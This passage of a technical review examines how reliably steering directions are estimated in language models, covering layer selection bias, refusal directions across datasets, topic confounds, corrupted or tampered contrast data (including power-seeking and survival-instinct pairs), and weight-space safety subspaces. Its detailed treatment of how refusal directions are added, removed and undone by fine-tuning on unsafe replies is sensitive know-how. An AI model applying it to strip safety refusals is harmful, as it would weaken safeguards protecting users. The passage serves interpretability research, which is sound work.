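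Scherbakov and colleagues found one mechanism that could lower both the noise ratio and the effective rank. They shifted activations slightly in Qwen3-8B and measured the response of the next feed-forward step, one of the two kinds of computation in each layer. At block 10, this step opposed shifts along random directions most strongly (−0.34), shifts along concept directions less (−0.19), and shifts along the directions of greatest variance hardly at all (−0.08). If this also holds for differences between prompts, weak scattered noise shrinks faster than the concept, which lowers the noise ratio, and the remaining noise becomes concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers the effective rank.

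The token position matters for similar reasons. At block 22 of the same model, the concept signal relative to noise was 2.16 on punctuation, 1.90 on function words and 1.64 on content words. The order was reversed at the input. Punctuation means little on its own, but in later layers it seems to collect information about the text before it.

### Directions that turn between layers

A direction can be estimated precisely at each of two layers and still differ between them. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared steering directions for risk-taking across the middle layers of four chat models. Directions built the same way had a cosine of about 0.5 when they were two layers apart, and close to chance when they were eight layers apart. One of the nine ways of building the direction still gave cosines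 of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. Wenkmann and Garreau note that Nicolson and colleagues had also found that a concept's direction differs between layers in image models.

Such turning needs no sampling error. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the mean difference at a later layer is

$$\Delta_m = \Delta_\ell + \sum_{b=\ell}^{m-1} u_b ,$$

where $u_b$ is the difference between the average outputs of block $b$ for the two groups. If $\Delta_\ell$ is $(3,0)$ and the layers in between add $(0,4)$, the later direction is $(3,4)$. The cosine between the two is 0.6, even with unlimited prompts.

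A researcher can separate a real change in direction between two layers from sampling error by estimating each layer's direction from a different half of the prompts. Suppose the cosine between the two layers' estimates is 0.45, and the cosine between estimates from the two halves is 0.9 within each layer. Sampling error then multiplies the true cosine by about $\sqrt{0.9\times0.9}=0.9$, so the true cosine is about $0.45/0.9=0.5$. If both estimates use the same prompts, sampling errors in the earlier layer carry over into the later one and can make the directions look more alike than they are.

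Comparisons between concepts or datasets should therefore use a common layer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), directions selected at different layers often aligned well, but a direction for one dataset, selected at layer 3, aligned with none of the others. Either the dataset or the unusually early layer could be the cause. Kocielnik and colleagues took cosines within each layer and then averaged them. Averaging the directions over layers before taking cosines changed their results by a factor of about eight.

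### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Researchers often try every layer, and sometimes several token positions, and keep the combination with the best score on a validation set. Suppose every candidate direction has a true accuracy of 80 percent, so that the choice makes no difference. With 50 validation prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the best of many candidates will score above 80 percent by chance.

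| Independent candidates | Expected best score, 50 prompts | Expected best score, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 88% | 83% |
| 32 (every layer) | 91% | 84% |
| 160 (every layer, five positions) | 94% | 85% |

Neighbouring layers give similar scores on the same prompts, so 32 layers may behave like 8 independent candidates. Picking the best of 8 would still produce an apparent gain of 8 points by chance alone.

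Real candidates usually do differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If a share $h^2$ of the variance in measured scores comes from true differences, the winner's score is too high by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, about 2.07 for 32 candidates. With $\sigma = 8$ points and $h^2 = 0.5$, the winner appears 16.6 points better than the average layer but is really 8.3 points better. Choosing the layer was worthwhile, but the score exaggerates the benefit.

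Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) show that this bias is largest when samples are small, noise is large and the candidates score almost equally. Adjacent layers often score almost equally, so choosing the wrong one reduces accuracy only slightly. But if a new prompt set shifts the choice by eight layers, the new direction may be almost perpendicular to the old one. Tsatsos's choice for Llama shifted by up to 11 layers.

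### Exposing the selection error

To find out how much of the winning score was luck, a researcher can fit the directions on one group of prompts, choose the layer and position on a second, and score the winner once on a third. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much choosing on the test data changes results for models of brain recordings. In 36 combinations of model and task, they compared the best layer on the test data with the layer they would have chosen using validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36, it reversed whether the chosen layer beat the final one. However, part of the 0.034 is a real loss in performance, because choosing with noisy validation data sometimes gives a poor layer.

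Averaging over layers instead of taking the peak also avoids the bias. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions for moral dilemmas lie closer to the two concepts in conflict than to unrelated ones. The gap was 0.074 when each dilemma used its best layer and 0.052 when averaged over all layers, so the effect was real, but choosing the best layer inflated it.

To test the choice of layer and position, a researcher can redraw the prompts, refit every direction, choose the layer and position again, and record which are chosen each time. The final directions will then differ between repeats because of both sampling error and any change of layer. Resampling only at the layer already chosen would miss the differences caused by changing layers.

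Eleven prompts per class are too few to divide into three groups. Huang and colleagues held out 18 models, so their correlation does not come from a window chosen to suit those models, but they scored the models with the same prompts they had used to build the directions. They had five prompt sets, so they could have chosen a window with each and checked whether the ranking of the 18 models changed. They would first have needed to write down a rule for choosing the window, because they had chosen the original one by eye.

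## The same behaviour measured with different prompt sets

Each source of prompts has a population direction, the direction that unlimited prompts from that source would give. Resampling prompts from one source can't measure how much these directions differ between sources (between-set variation). For refusal, this variation is larger than the sampling error of a typical prompt set.

### Cosines among eleven kinds of refusal

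Joad and colleagues found widely varying cosines between the directions for their 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. They give 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. Seven of the categories concern safety or content policy. The other four cover requests that the model cannot fulfil or understand, such as incomplete questions.

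| Pair of categories | Pairs | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or content policy | 21 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both about capability or unclear requests | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One of each | 28 | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Ten of the 11 directions were estimated with benign prompts from the same pool, WildGuard-Mix, so each runs from nearly the same benign mean to the mean of one category. If the benign mean and two category means are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions meet at the benign mean at an angle of 60 degrees. Their cosine is then 0.5, even if the two categories have nothing in common. A cosine of 0.5 between two of these directions is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, although it is far above the chance level. The cosine of 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and assistance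 with crimes is much stronger evidence.

The choice of datasets also seems to affect the estimated direction. For nine categories, the non-compliant prompts came from CoCoNot or SorryBench and the benign prompts from WildGuard-Mix, so any constant difference in style between the datasets becomes part of the direction. CoCoNot's safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for the four capability and unclear-request categories, which also come from CoCoNot. SorryBench's four directions have an average cosine of 0.48 with the same four. The average is only 0.24 for the WildGuard-Mix direction and 0.12 for the XSTest direction, each of which was estimated from harmful and benign prompts in a single dataset.

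Joad and colleagues point out that clustering the categories by cosine groups CoCoNot's safety category with the other safety categories, not with the rest of CoCoNot. This shows the dataset is not the main influence on the cosines, but it can still raise them.

### A model with two kinds of error

Joad and colleagues also used two sources to estimate directions for the contrast between refused harmful and answered benign prompts. The directions from their large training pool had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with a direction from XSTest.

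A model with two error terms can separate the causes of this disagreement. Suppose the estimate from source $s$, with $n$ prompts per class, is

$$\hat v_s = D + b_s + e_s .$$

$D$ is the part that all sources share, $b_s$ is the source's own deviation from it, and $e_s$ is the sampling error. If the deviations of different sources are independent, with an average squared length of $B$, and $S$ is the summed variance of both groups as before, then

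$$\cos(\hat v_1,\hat v_2) \approx \frac{1}{1+\beta+\rho/n}, \qquad \beta=\frac{B}{\|D\|^2}, \quad \rho=\frac{S}{\|D\|^2}.$$

More prompts shrink $\rho/n$ but leave $\beta$ alone, so the cosine can never rise above $1/(1+\beta)$.

Fitting the model to the 0.70 requires the sample sizes on both sides. The XSTest direction came from 161 refused harmful and 194 answered benign prompts. At Gemma's noise ratio of 2.7, its cosine to its own population direction should be about 0.99. The training side probably consisted of repeated samples of 32 prompts per class, because Joad and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.11 and two fixed directions would have only one cosine. Each such sample has a cosine of 0.96 to the training pool's population direction. Dividing out both errors gives

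$$\frac{0.70}{0.96\times0.99} \approx 0.73,$$

so $\beta$ is about 0.36.

The noise ratio $R$ uses the length of a source's own population direction. The square of that length is $1+\beta$ times the squared length of the shared part, so $\rho = 2.7\times1.36 \approx 3.7$. At 32 prompts per class, the sampling term is 0.115, and between-set variation is about three times as large. If the training side was the full pool instead, the limit is 0.71 and between-set variation is 3.5 times the sampling term.

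| Prompts per class from each source | Predicted cosine between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.72 |
| unlimited | 0.73 |

The limit is more certain than the factor of three. If the conflicting table value of 0.92 for small samples were correct, the limit would still be only 0.77, but between-set variation would fall to 1.3 times the sampling term. The standard deviation of 0.11 is also larger than expected. With noise in about 30 directions, samples of 32 prompts would give about 0.04, so something else may have varied between the comparisons.

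Directions from other pairs of sources are less similar. The directions for general safety refusals from WildGuard-Mix, XSTest and CoCoNot have pairwise cosines of 0.55 to 0.66. Correcting for sampling error raises them only to between 0.56 and 0.68.

The choice of contrast also matters. Joad and colleagues compared the training pool with XSTest for two contrasts that hold harmfulness fixed. The corrected figures below assume XSTest has the same noise ratios as the training pool.

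| Contrast | Reported cosine between sources | Corrected for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful vs answered benign | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Refused harmful vs answered harmful | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Refused benign vs answered benign | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The contrast within harmful prompts is noisier than the usual contrast between harmful and benign prompts, but it transfers better between sources. A plausible reason is that what separates harmful from benign prompts varies between the two sources, and the contrast within harmful prompts doesn't use the benign ones.

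The contrast within benign prompts hardly transfers. XSTest's direction for refused benign prompts has a cosine of only 0.15 with the training pool's. XSTest's benign prompts deliberately use alarming words, so the 23 that the model refused probably resembled harmful prompts. The model may have refused benign prompts in the training pool for other reasons. Consistent with this, XSTest's direction for refused benign prompts has a much higher cosine, 0.53, with the training pool's usual refusal direction.

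### Seven formats for the same questions

Prompt sets can give different directions even when they cover the same topics. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun built directions from seven prompt formats for each of 36 behaviours. The formats gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour.

Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction format gave very consistent directions. Each format adds constant features, such as an instruction or an answer letter, and using more prompts in that format doesn't average them out.

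Although the format changes the direction, overall steering performance was similar across formats, and behaviours that responded well to one format tended to respond well to the others. The choice of behaviour therefore seems to matter more for steering than the choice of format.

### When one group has more of a topic

Topic affects a difference in means when the two groups contain it in different proportions. Let $\delta$ be the behaviour's own contribution, and let $t$ be the difference between the mean activation for one topic and the mean for all others. If that topic makes up a share $p$ of the prompts with the behaviour and $q$ of those without it, then

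$$\Delta = \delta + (p-q)\,t .$$

If a topic makes up the same share of both contrasted prompt sets, it cancels out of the estimated direction. If it makes up 60 percent of one set and 40 percent of the other, and its vector is perpendicular to the behaviour vector and four times as long, the topic contributes 0.8 times as much to the estimate as the behaviour does. This lowers the cosine between the estimate and the behaviour vector to 0.78, and collecting more prompts in the same proportions does not raise it.

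*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a direct test from October 2026. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topic groups. They built one dataset with the natural mix of topics and another of equal size with about 90 percent of its examples from one group. Each concept's direction was its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means.

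| Method and data | Steering score (0 to 2) | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, natural mix | 0.565 | not given |
| Mean difference, skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Mean difference, skewed, known topic direction removed | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive subspace, skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew cut the mean difference's score by 46 percent. The direction's cosine with the topic was 0.849, so 72 percent of its squared length lay along the topic. If the concept was perpendicular to the topic, at most 53 percent of the direction's length could lie along the concept.

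With shares of 90 and 20 percent, a topic vector needs to be only 2.3 times as long as the concept's own contribution to have this effect.

The paper's correction compares the target concept with other concepts. For each concept, the researchers compute a scatter matrix, the average of $hh^\top$ over its activations $h$ after subtracting the average of all concept means. They then take the top $k$ eigenvectors of

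$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar S_{\text{others}}$$

and project the mean difference onto the subspace that they span. Here, $\bar S_{\text{others}}$ is the average scatter matrix of the other concepts, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise directions in which they also vary.

The choice of $r$ can change which dimension the projection keeps. Suppose it keeps only one, and the target's scatter is 1.5 along the concept and 4.5 along the topic, while the other concepts' average scatter is 0.5 and 3. With $r=1$, the concept scores 1.0 and the topic 1.5, so the projection keeps the topic. With $r=2$, they score 0.5 and −1.5, so it keeps the concept. In the main experiments, the researchers chose $k$ and $r$ for each concept by steering performance, which requires a working measure of the behaviour.

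The correction recovered most of the loss without topic labels, but its score on the skewed data was still 12 percent below its score on the natural mix. To estimate the scatter matrices, it also needs enough examples of other concepts that vary in topic.

Joad and colleagues checked whether topics could explain the differences among their refusal categories. They sorted the non-compliant prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every category covered many of them. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories. This rules out a simple division by topic, but the formula above depends on each topic's share of the prompts, which could still differ between categories. The AxBench data was skewed even though it contained some examples from other topics.

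Their other check is more informative because it shows that the direction depends on more than topic. They rewrote 32 non-compliant prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, rebuilt the direction, and used it to steer the model on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26.

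The other rewrites give weaker support. Three rewrites towards safety raised the number of safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and two others had no measurable effect. Joad and colleagues compared the model's replies, not the angles between the original and rebuilt directions, so how much the topic contributes remains unknown.

### Corrupted contrast data

A prompt set can also mix sources by accident or through tampering. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 40 percent of 800 training pairs for six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, in three open models. They replaced pairs with random text, swapped the labels within pairs, or inserted pairs for a different behaviour. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10 to 20 percent of the pairs but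 often became much weaker beyond that.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this pattern. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is random text with no average difference, the mean difference shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. If the same share has swapped labels, it shrinks to $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$. In both cases, the expected direction stays the same. Pairs for another behaviour, with mean difference $\Delta'$, give

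$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta+\varepsilon\Delta',$$

which can point elsewhere. The table assumes that $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ are equally long, and uses cosines of −0.67 and 0.80 that Anderson and colleagues measured between pairs of behaviours.

| Share corrupted | Length left after label swaps | Cosine to $\Delta$, opposed behaviour added | Cosine to $\Delta$, similar behaviour added |
|---|---|---|---|
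| 10% | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Anderson and colleagues likewise found that random text and swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, while pairs for another behaviour also changed its direction. Rescaling the vector before use would therefore avoid most of the damage from random text and swapped labels.

This tolerance depends on having many pairs. Swapping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels shrinks the mean difference but not the noise, so the noise ratio rises from $R$ to $R/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. With 20 percent of the labels swapped, a ratio of 2.7 becomes 7.5. The expected cosine is still above 0.99 with 800 pairs, but with 32 pairs it falls from 0.96 to 0.90.

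Anderson and colleagues then replaced the ordinary mean of each class with robust means, which limit the influence of unusual points. An estimator by Lee and Valiant, which starts from the ordinary mean and gives less weight to activations far from it, worked best. When up to 30 percent of the data was random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one computed from clean data. The estimator also reversed most of the damage from swapped labels and from opposed behaviours. For swapped labels, it did this mainly by restoring the vector's length.

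It was unreliable when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one. In a wealth-seeking dataset with added power-seeking pairs, it moved the direction closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because it gave less weight to the genuine wealth-seeking examples.

Other robust estimators, including median-of-means and a method that searches for outliers to delete, gave almost the same result as the ordinary mean. The robust mean usually worked less well when applied to the paired differences instead of to each class. With about 8,000 training pairs, results varied less between runs, but corruption still caused damage, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of it.

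A high noise ratio $R$ may explain why outliers are hard to find. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are swapped and both classes have the same variance. At $R=2.7$, a mislabelled activation is typically 1.41 times the length of $\Delta$ from the class average, compared with 1.18 for a correctly labelled one. At $R=24$, the distances are 3.56 and 3.47, so distance from the average barely helps identify the wrong labels.

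A robust mean also does not correct for an unrepresentative source of prompts. If 90 percent of the harmful prompts concern one topic, the other 10 percent look like outliers, and an estimator that gives them less weight would increase the skew toward that topic.

### What matched pairs, balanced topics and several sources fix

Matched pairs cancel out differences in topic, even for topics that nobody has labelled. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and nearly the same wording. Each set contains a request about something fictional or unknowable, a request that is unsafe to fulfil, and an answerable version of each. The cosine similarity between the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

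The figure for Gemma-2-9B-IT was 0.71. In the same model, the average between Joad and colleagues' safety categories and their capability and unclear-request categories was 0.42. Each refusal prompt also had its own answerable version, so the agreement cannot have come from a shared benign mean.

Matching may explain part of the difference, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Son and colleagues report results from the layer where the two directions agree most, while Joad and colleagues used a fixed layer, and the studies examined different kinds of refusal. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, which excludes borderline cases.

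Matching prompts in pairs can't remove a difference that recurs in every pair. Most of the pairs for knowledge-based refusals replace a real thing with a fictional one, so the direction estimated from them may partly track whether the prompt mentions something fictional.

When researchers can't write closely matched pairs, they can balance topics instead. Balancing makes $p-q$ zero for every labelled topic, but it leaves differences in length, tone and format, and more sampling noise than matching does. It also doesn't ensure that the direction applies to topics outside the set, where the model may represent the behaviour differently.

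Using several sources reduces errors that differ from source to source, including unidentified ones. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of questions that a model can't answer reliably, covering missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. The directions from the three datasets had cosines of 0.24 to 0.57 with each other. Lim and colleagues scaled them to unit length and took their first singular vector, which was almost identical to their average. This combined direction had cosines of 0.60 to 0.88 with the original directions.

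Those cosines overstate the agreement, because each original direction is part of the combination. Even if three directions are perpendicular, their average has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, barely below the lowest figure. If the three directions had cosines of 0.4 with each other, their average would have a cosine of 0.77 with each one. In that case, the average of two directions would have a cosine of 0.48 with the third, which is a fairer measure of how well a combined direction would carry over to a new dataset.

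The two-part model shows how much several sources could help with refusal. If a researcher averages the directions from $K$ sources with $n$ prompts per class each, the cosine to the shared direction $D$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\beta+\rho/n)/K}} .$$

The table uses the values fitted to the 0.70 and keeps the total at 128 prompts per class, except in the last row.

| Sources | Prompts per class from each | Cosine to the shared direction | Angle |
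|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.85 | 32° |
| 2 | 64 | 0.91 | 25° |
| 4 | 32 | 0.95 | 19° |
| 8 | 16 | 0.97 | 15° |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.86 | 31° |

Two sources with 64 prompts per class each give a better estimate than unlimited prompts from one source. These figures are based on a single pair of sources, and they assume that each source deviates from the shared direction independently. Sources copied from one another improve the estimate less. If the harmful prompts in every source are shorter than the benign ones, the difference in length becomes part of $D$, and adding more such sources will not remove it.

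## Different directions that have the same effect

Averaging across several prompt sources brings an estimate closer to the direction they share, but that direction may be only one of many that would work for steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that we can never identify one steering vector as the correct one from a model's behaviour. If so, even a perfectly stable estimate may not be the direction the model uses.

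### Components that later layers ignore

The later layers turn an activation $h$ into logits $o(h)$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

$$o(h+\alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v ,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the output. For example, if $J$ passes on only the first two of three coordinates, $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,5)$ give identical logits, although they are 66 degrees apart.

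The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that real models have such a $v_0$. The Jacobian has tens of thousands of rows, one per vocabulary token, and only a few thousand columns, so it need not send any nonzero vector exactly to zero. It also changes with the prompt, and it would have to send the same $v_0$ to zero for every prompt. In practice, one can expect at most that many directions have weak effects.

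Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the ignored space from activations on 200 prompts. They found noticeable variance in only about 60 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated the rest as having no effect. But activations on 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, so at least 95 percent of Llama's dimensions and 90 percent of Qwen's would show no variance, regardless of how later layers used them. Adding a direction in which activations rarely vary can also have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variance are the same as those with no effect.

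Even if some directions have no effect on the later layers, part of the steering vector is still unique. All vectors with the same $Jv$ have the same component in the row space of $J$, and this component is the shortest vector with that $Jv$. In the example, it is $(2,1,0)$.

Directions can also be equivalent in a looser sense, because researchers usually measure one trait rather than every logit. To first order, adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes a trait score by $\alpha\, g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. If $g=(1,0)$, the perpendicular vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ raise the score equally. In a space of thousands of dimensions, up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with $g$. Steering along any of them would change the trait, but would require five times the strength needed along $g$.

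### Adding random perpendicular vectors

To test their argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered both models for five traits, using mean differences from 50 prompt pairs at the middle layer. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the trait scores on 100 new prompts. They used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible.

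With ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these effects are close to what chance alone would produce.

However, the added vector may have been tiny compared with the original vectors, whose lengths Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report. If an original vector had length 1, the addition turned it by 45 degrees, but if it had length 20, by only 3 degrees. They repeated the test at strengths up to 3, but this scaled the original and added vectors equally, so the angle did not change.

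The test would also have given this result if a single direction controlled the trait. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of 1/64 along any particular direction, so adding it would barely change the component along the controlling direction.

Two further tests gave less uniform results. With 50 random directions per trait, the average effect size exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. The other test used prompts similar to those used to compute the steering vectors, prompts on new topics and prompts in new genres. On the similar prompts, effect sizes reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these large effects to noisy classifier scores, but noisier scores make $d$ smaller for a given gap between averages. Small samples are a better explanation. If they divided their 50 evaluation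 prompts evenly among the three settings, each $d$ would have a standard error of about 0.35, which is also too large for the test to establish equivalence.

Another experiment did match the lengths. It measured how far the next-token logits moved when steering began, when a perpendicular vector of equal length was added to the steering vector, and when a random vector of equal length replaced it. The table gives four of the ten results.

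| Model and trait | Steering alone | Perpendicular vector added | Random vector substituted | Substitution predicted by Pythagoras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |

Across all ten, adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as far as steering did. If adding it had no effect on the later layers, the figure would be close to zero.

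Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as substituting one. Simple geometry predicts such ratios. Substitution removes the original effect and adds a new one, so if the two effects are perpendicular, they form the short sides of a right triangle and the total change is the long side. If they were also equally strong, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, which is close to all five Qwen results.

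They also suggest that a random addition changes many words without consistently raising or lowering the trait. This is plausible, but it would mean that the vectors have the same effect on the trait score and different effects on the model's output.

### Two directions with a cosine of −0.54

Mean differences and principal components give directions that are far apart, so comparing them avoids the problem of tiny additions. The two directions still produced trait scores that differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations in each of the ten combinations of trait and model.

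This result could mean either that both directions steered well or that neither had much effect. The comparison includes no scores from the unsteered model, so it can't distinguish the two.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which makes the second explanation more likely. Reversing the sign reverses the first-order effect, so if the components had strong effects and random signs, about half of them would have pushed the trait the wrong way. The chance of all ten pushing it the right way would be about one in a thousand. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so Venkatesh and Kurapath did not choose the signs to match the mean differences, though they could have chosen them by effect.

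For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, the principal component points substantially against the mean difference. If both vectors had the same length and the same effect, the rest of the component would have to steer sentiment 1.8 times as strongly as the mean difference does. That is possible, but a simpler explanation would be that both vectors have weak effects.

The prompt formats that Braun and colleagues tested performed similarly. This is better evidence that different directions can work, because every format also beat no steering on average. For the six least steerable behaviours, however, some formats had a negative average effect, so similar results there would mean only that the directions failed in similar ways.

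More evidence comes from steering vectors that researchers train instead of computing from averages. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) includes tasks in which a model learns that a code name such as "City 12345" stands for a real city. Vectors trained for the same task from different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another and with a vector computed by averaging activations, even though the averaged vector performed well on the test set in early layers. A likely reason is that training does not push the vectors to lose components that don't affect the objective.

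*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that the direction from layer 3 that aligned with none of the others still changed behaviour on another dataset. This is weaker evidence that different directions can have the same effect, because the layers in between may turn the early vector into something close to the later ones. The vectors could then act through the same direction despite their low cosine similarity.

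### The mean difference is still well defined

The population direction is still a single vector for a given model, layer, token position and prompt source, whether or not the model uses every part of it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also give a statistical argument that more data cannot resolve the ambiguity for someone trying to recover a steering vector from the model's outputs. The outputs contain no information about a component that never affects them. A difference in means, however, comes from the activations, where that component is as easy to measure as any other with the same variance.

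### Eleven refusal directions and one trade-off

Joad and colleagues found a clearer case of different directions with similar effects when they steered Gemma at several strengths. The table gives the range across their 11 refusal directions.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
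| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

They conclude that all the directions act as one control for refusal, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The similar results at strength 100 are weak evidence for this, because refusal is close to its maximum there. At strength 30, the directions' effects look quite different. But some directions may need more strength than others, so a fairer comparison is between settings with similar refusal rates on benign prompts.

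| Direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Assistance with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| XSTest | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The directions for XSTest and unsupported requests have a cosine similarity of only 0.10, yet they gave almost the same result at these two strengths. This supports the idea that they share a trade-off, although refusal rates on harmful prompts were so close to 100 percent that the test could have missed moderate differences.

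The figures at strength 10 seem inconsistent with the test set that Joad and colleagues describe. The unsteered model refuses half of the benign prompts in that set, so steering towards refusal should not lower the share to between 20 and 29 percent. They may have used different prompts for these measurements. The comparison between directions would still hold if all 11 were tested on the same prompts.

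Not every vector steers refusal. Vectors built from random sparse autoencoder features had much weaker effects. In Qwen-7B-Chat, steering with the direction for incomplete requests left refusal rates at 50 percent for harmful prompts and 47 percent for benign ones, about the same as without steering.

The 11 directions could have similar effects because they share a common component. According to the published cosines, each direction has a cosine of 0.57 to 0.96 with the average of all 11, compared with 0.30 if they were mutually perpendicular. Steering along any of them therefore also moves the activation along the average. Because ten of the directions share a pool of benign prompts, the common component may partly represent how a prompt differs from an ordinary request. No simple explanation fits XSTest, whose direction has the lowest cosine with the average but steers as strongly as the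 direction for crimes.

Joad and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared autoencoder features. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. That can't be right, because some pairs of lists in their tables share only 731 to 787 features. Even those overlaps are far above the 61 expected by chance, but they may be partly due to how ties were broken. Few features are active on any one prompt, so many of the 1,000 may have scored zero, and breaking ties in a fixed order would put the same ones in every list.

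The model refused differently depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reason given in 25 steered replies per direction.

| Direction, in Gemma | Most common kind of refusal | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | the model lacks the ability | 100% |
| Unsupported requests | the model lacks the ability | 100% |
| Incomplete requests | the request is unclear | 76% |
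| Assistance with crimes | the request is harmful | 88% |
| Safety prompts from WildGuard-Mix | the request is harmful | 100% |

The contrast was less sharp in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human mostly produced safety refusals. Even so, the Gemma results show that two directions can produce refusals at similar rates while leading the model to give users very different explanations, so whether the directions are equivalent depends on what researchers measure.

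The directions also stop being equivalent when researchers remove them instead of adding them. The effect of removal on refusal varied widely between categories. Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while removing it subtracts only the component an activation already has along that direction. Two vectors that change refusal equally when added can therefore have very different effects when removed.

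### Tests for a separate safety subspace

The shared trade-off may mean that safety has no directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in five open Llama and Qwen models. They concluded that no linear subspace captures safety separately from general learning.

Most of their tests concern the models' weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the top singular vectors of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems or on unsafe replies, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay in that subspace.

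The subspace held about the same share of both changes, and its top directions had stronger effects than randomly chosen ones on both mathematics and harmfulness. With a quarter of the dimensions, the published averages imply that the top directions preserved 21 percentage points more of the increase in harmfulness than random singular vectors did, but only about 10 points more of the gain in mathematics. The second figure is rough because the accuracies are rounded, but the top directions may be somewhat specialised for safety.

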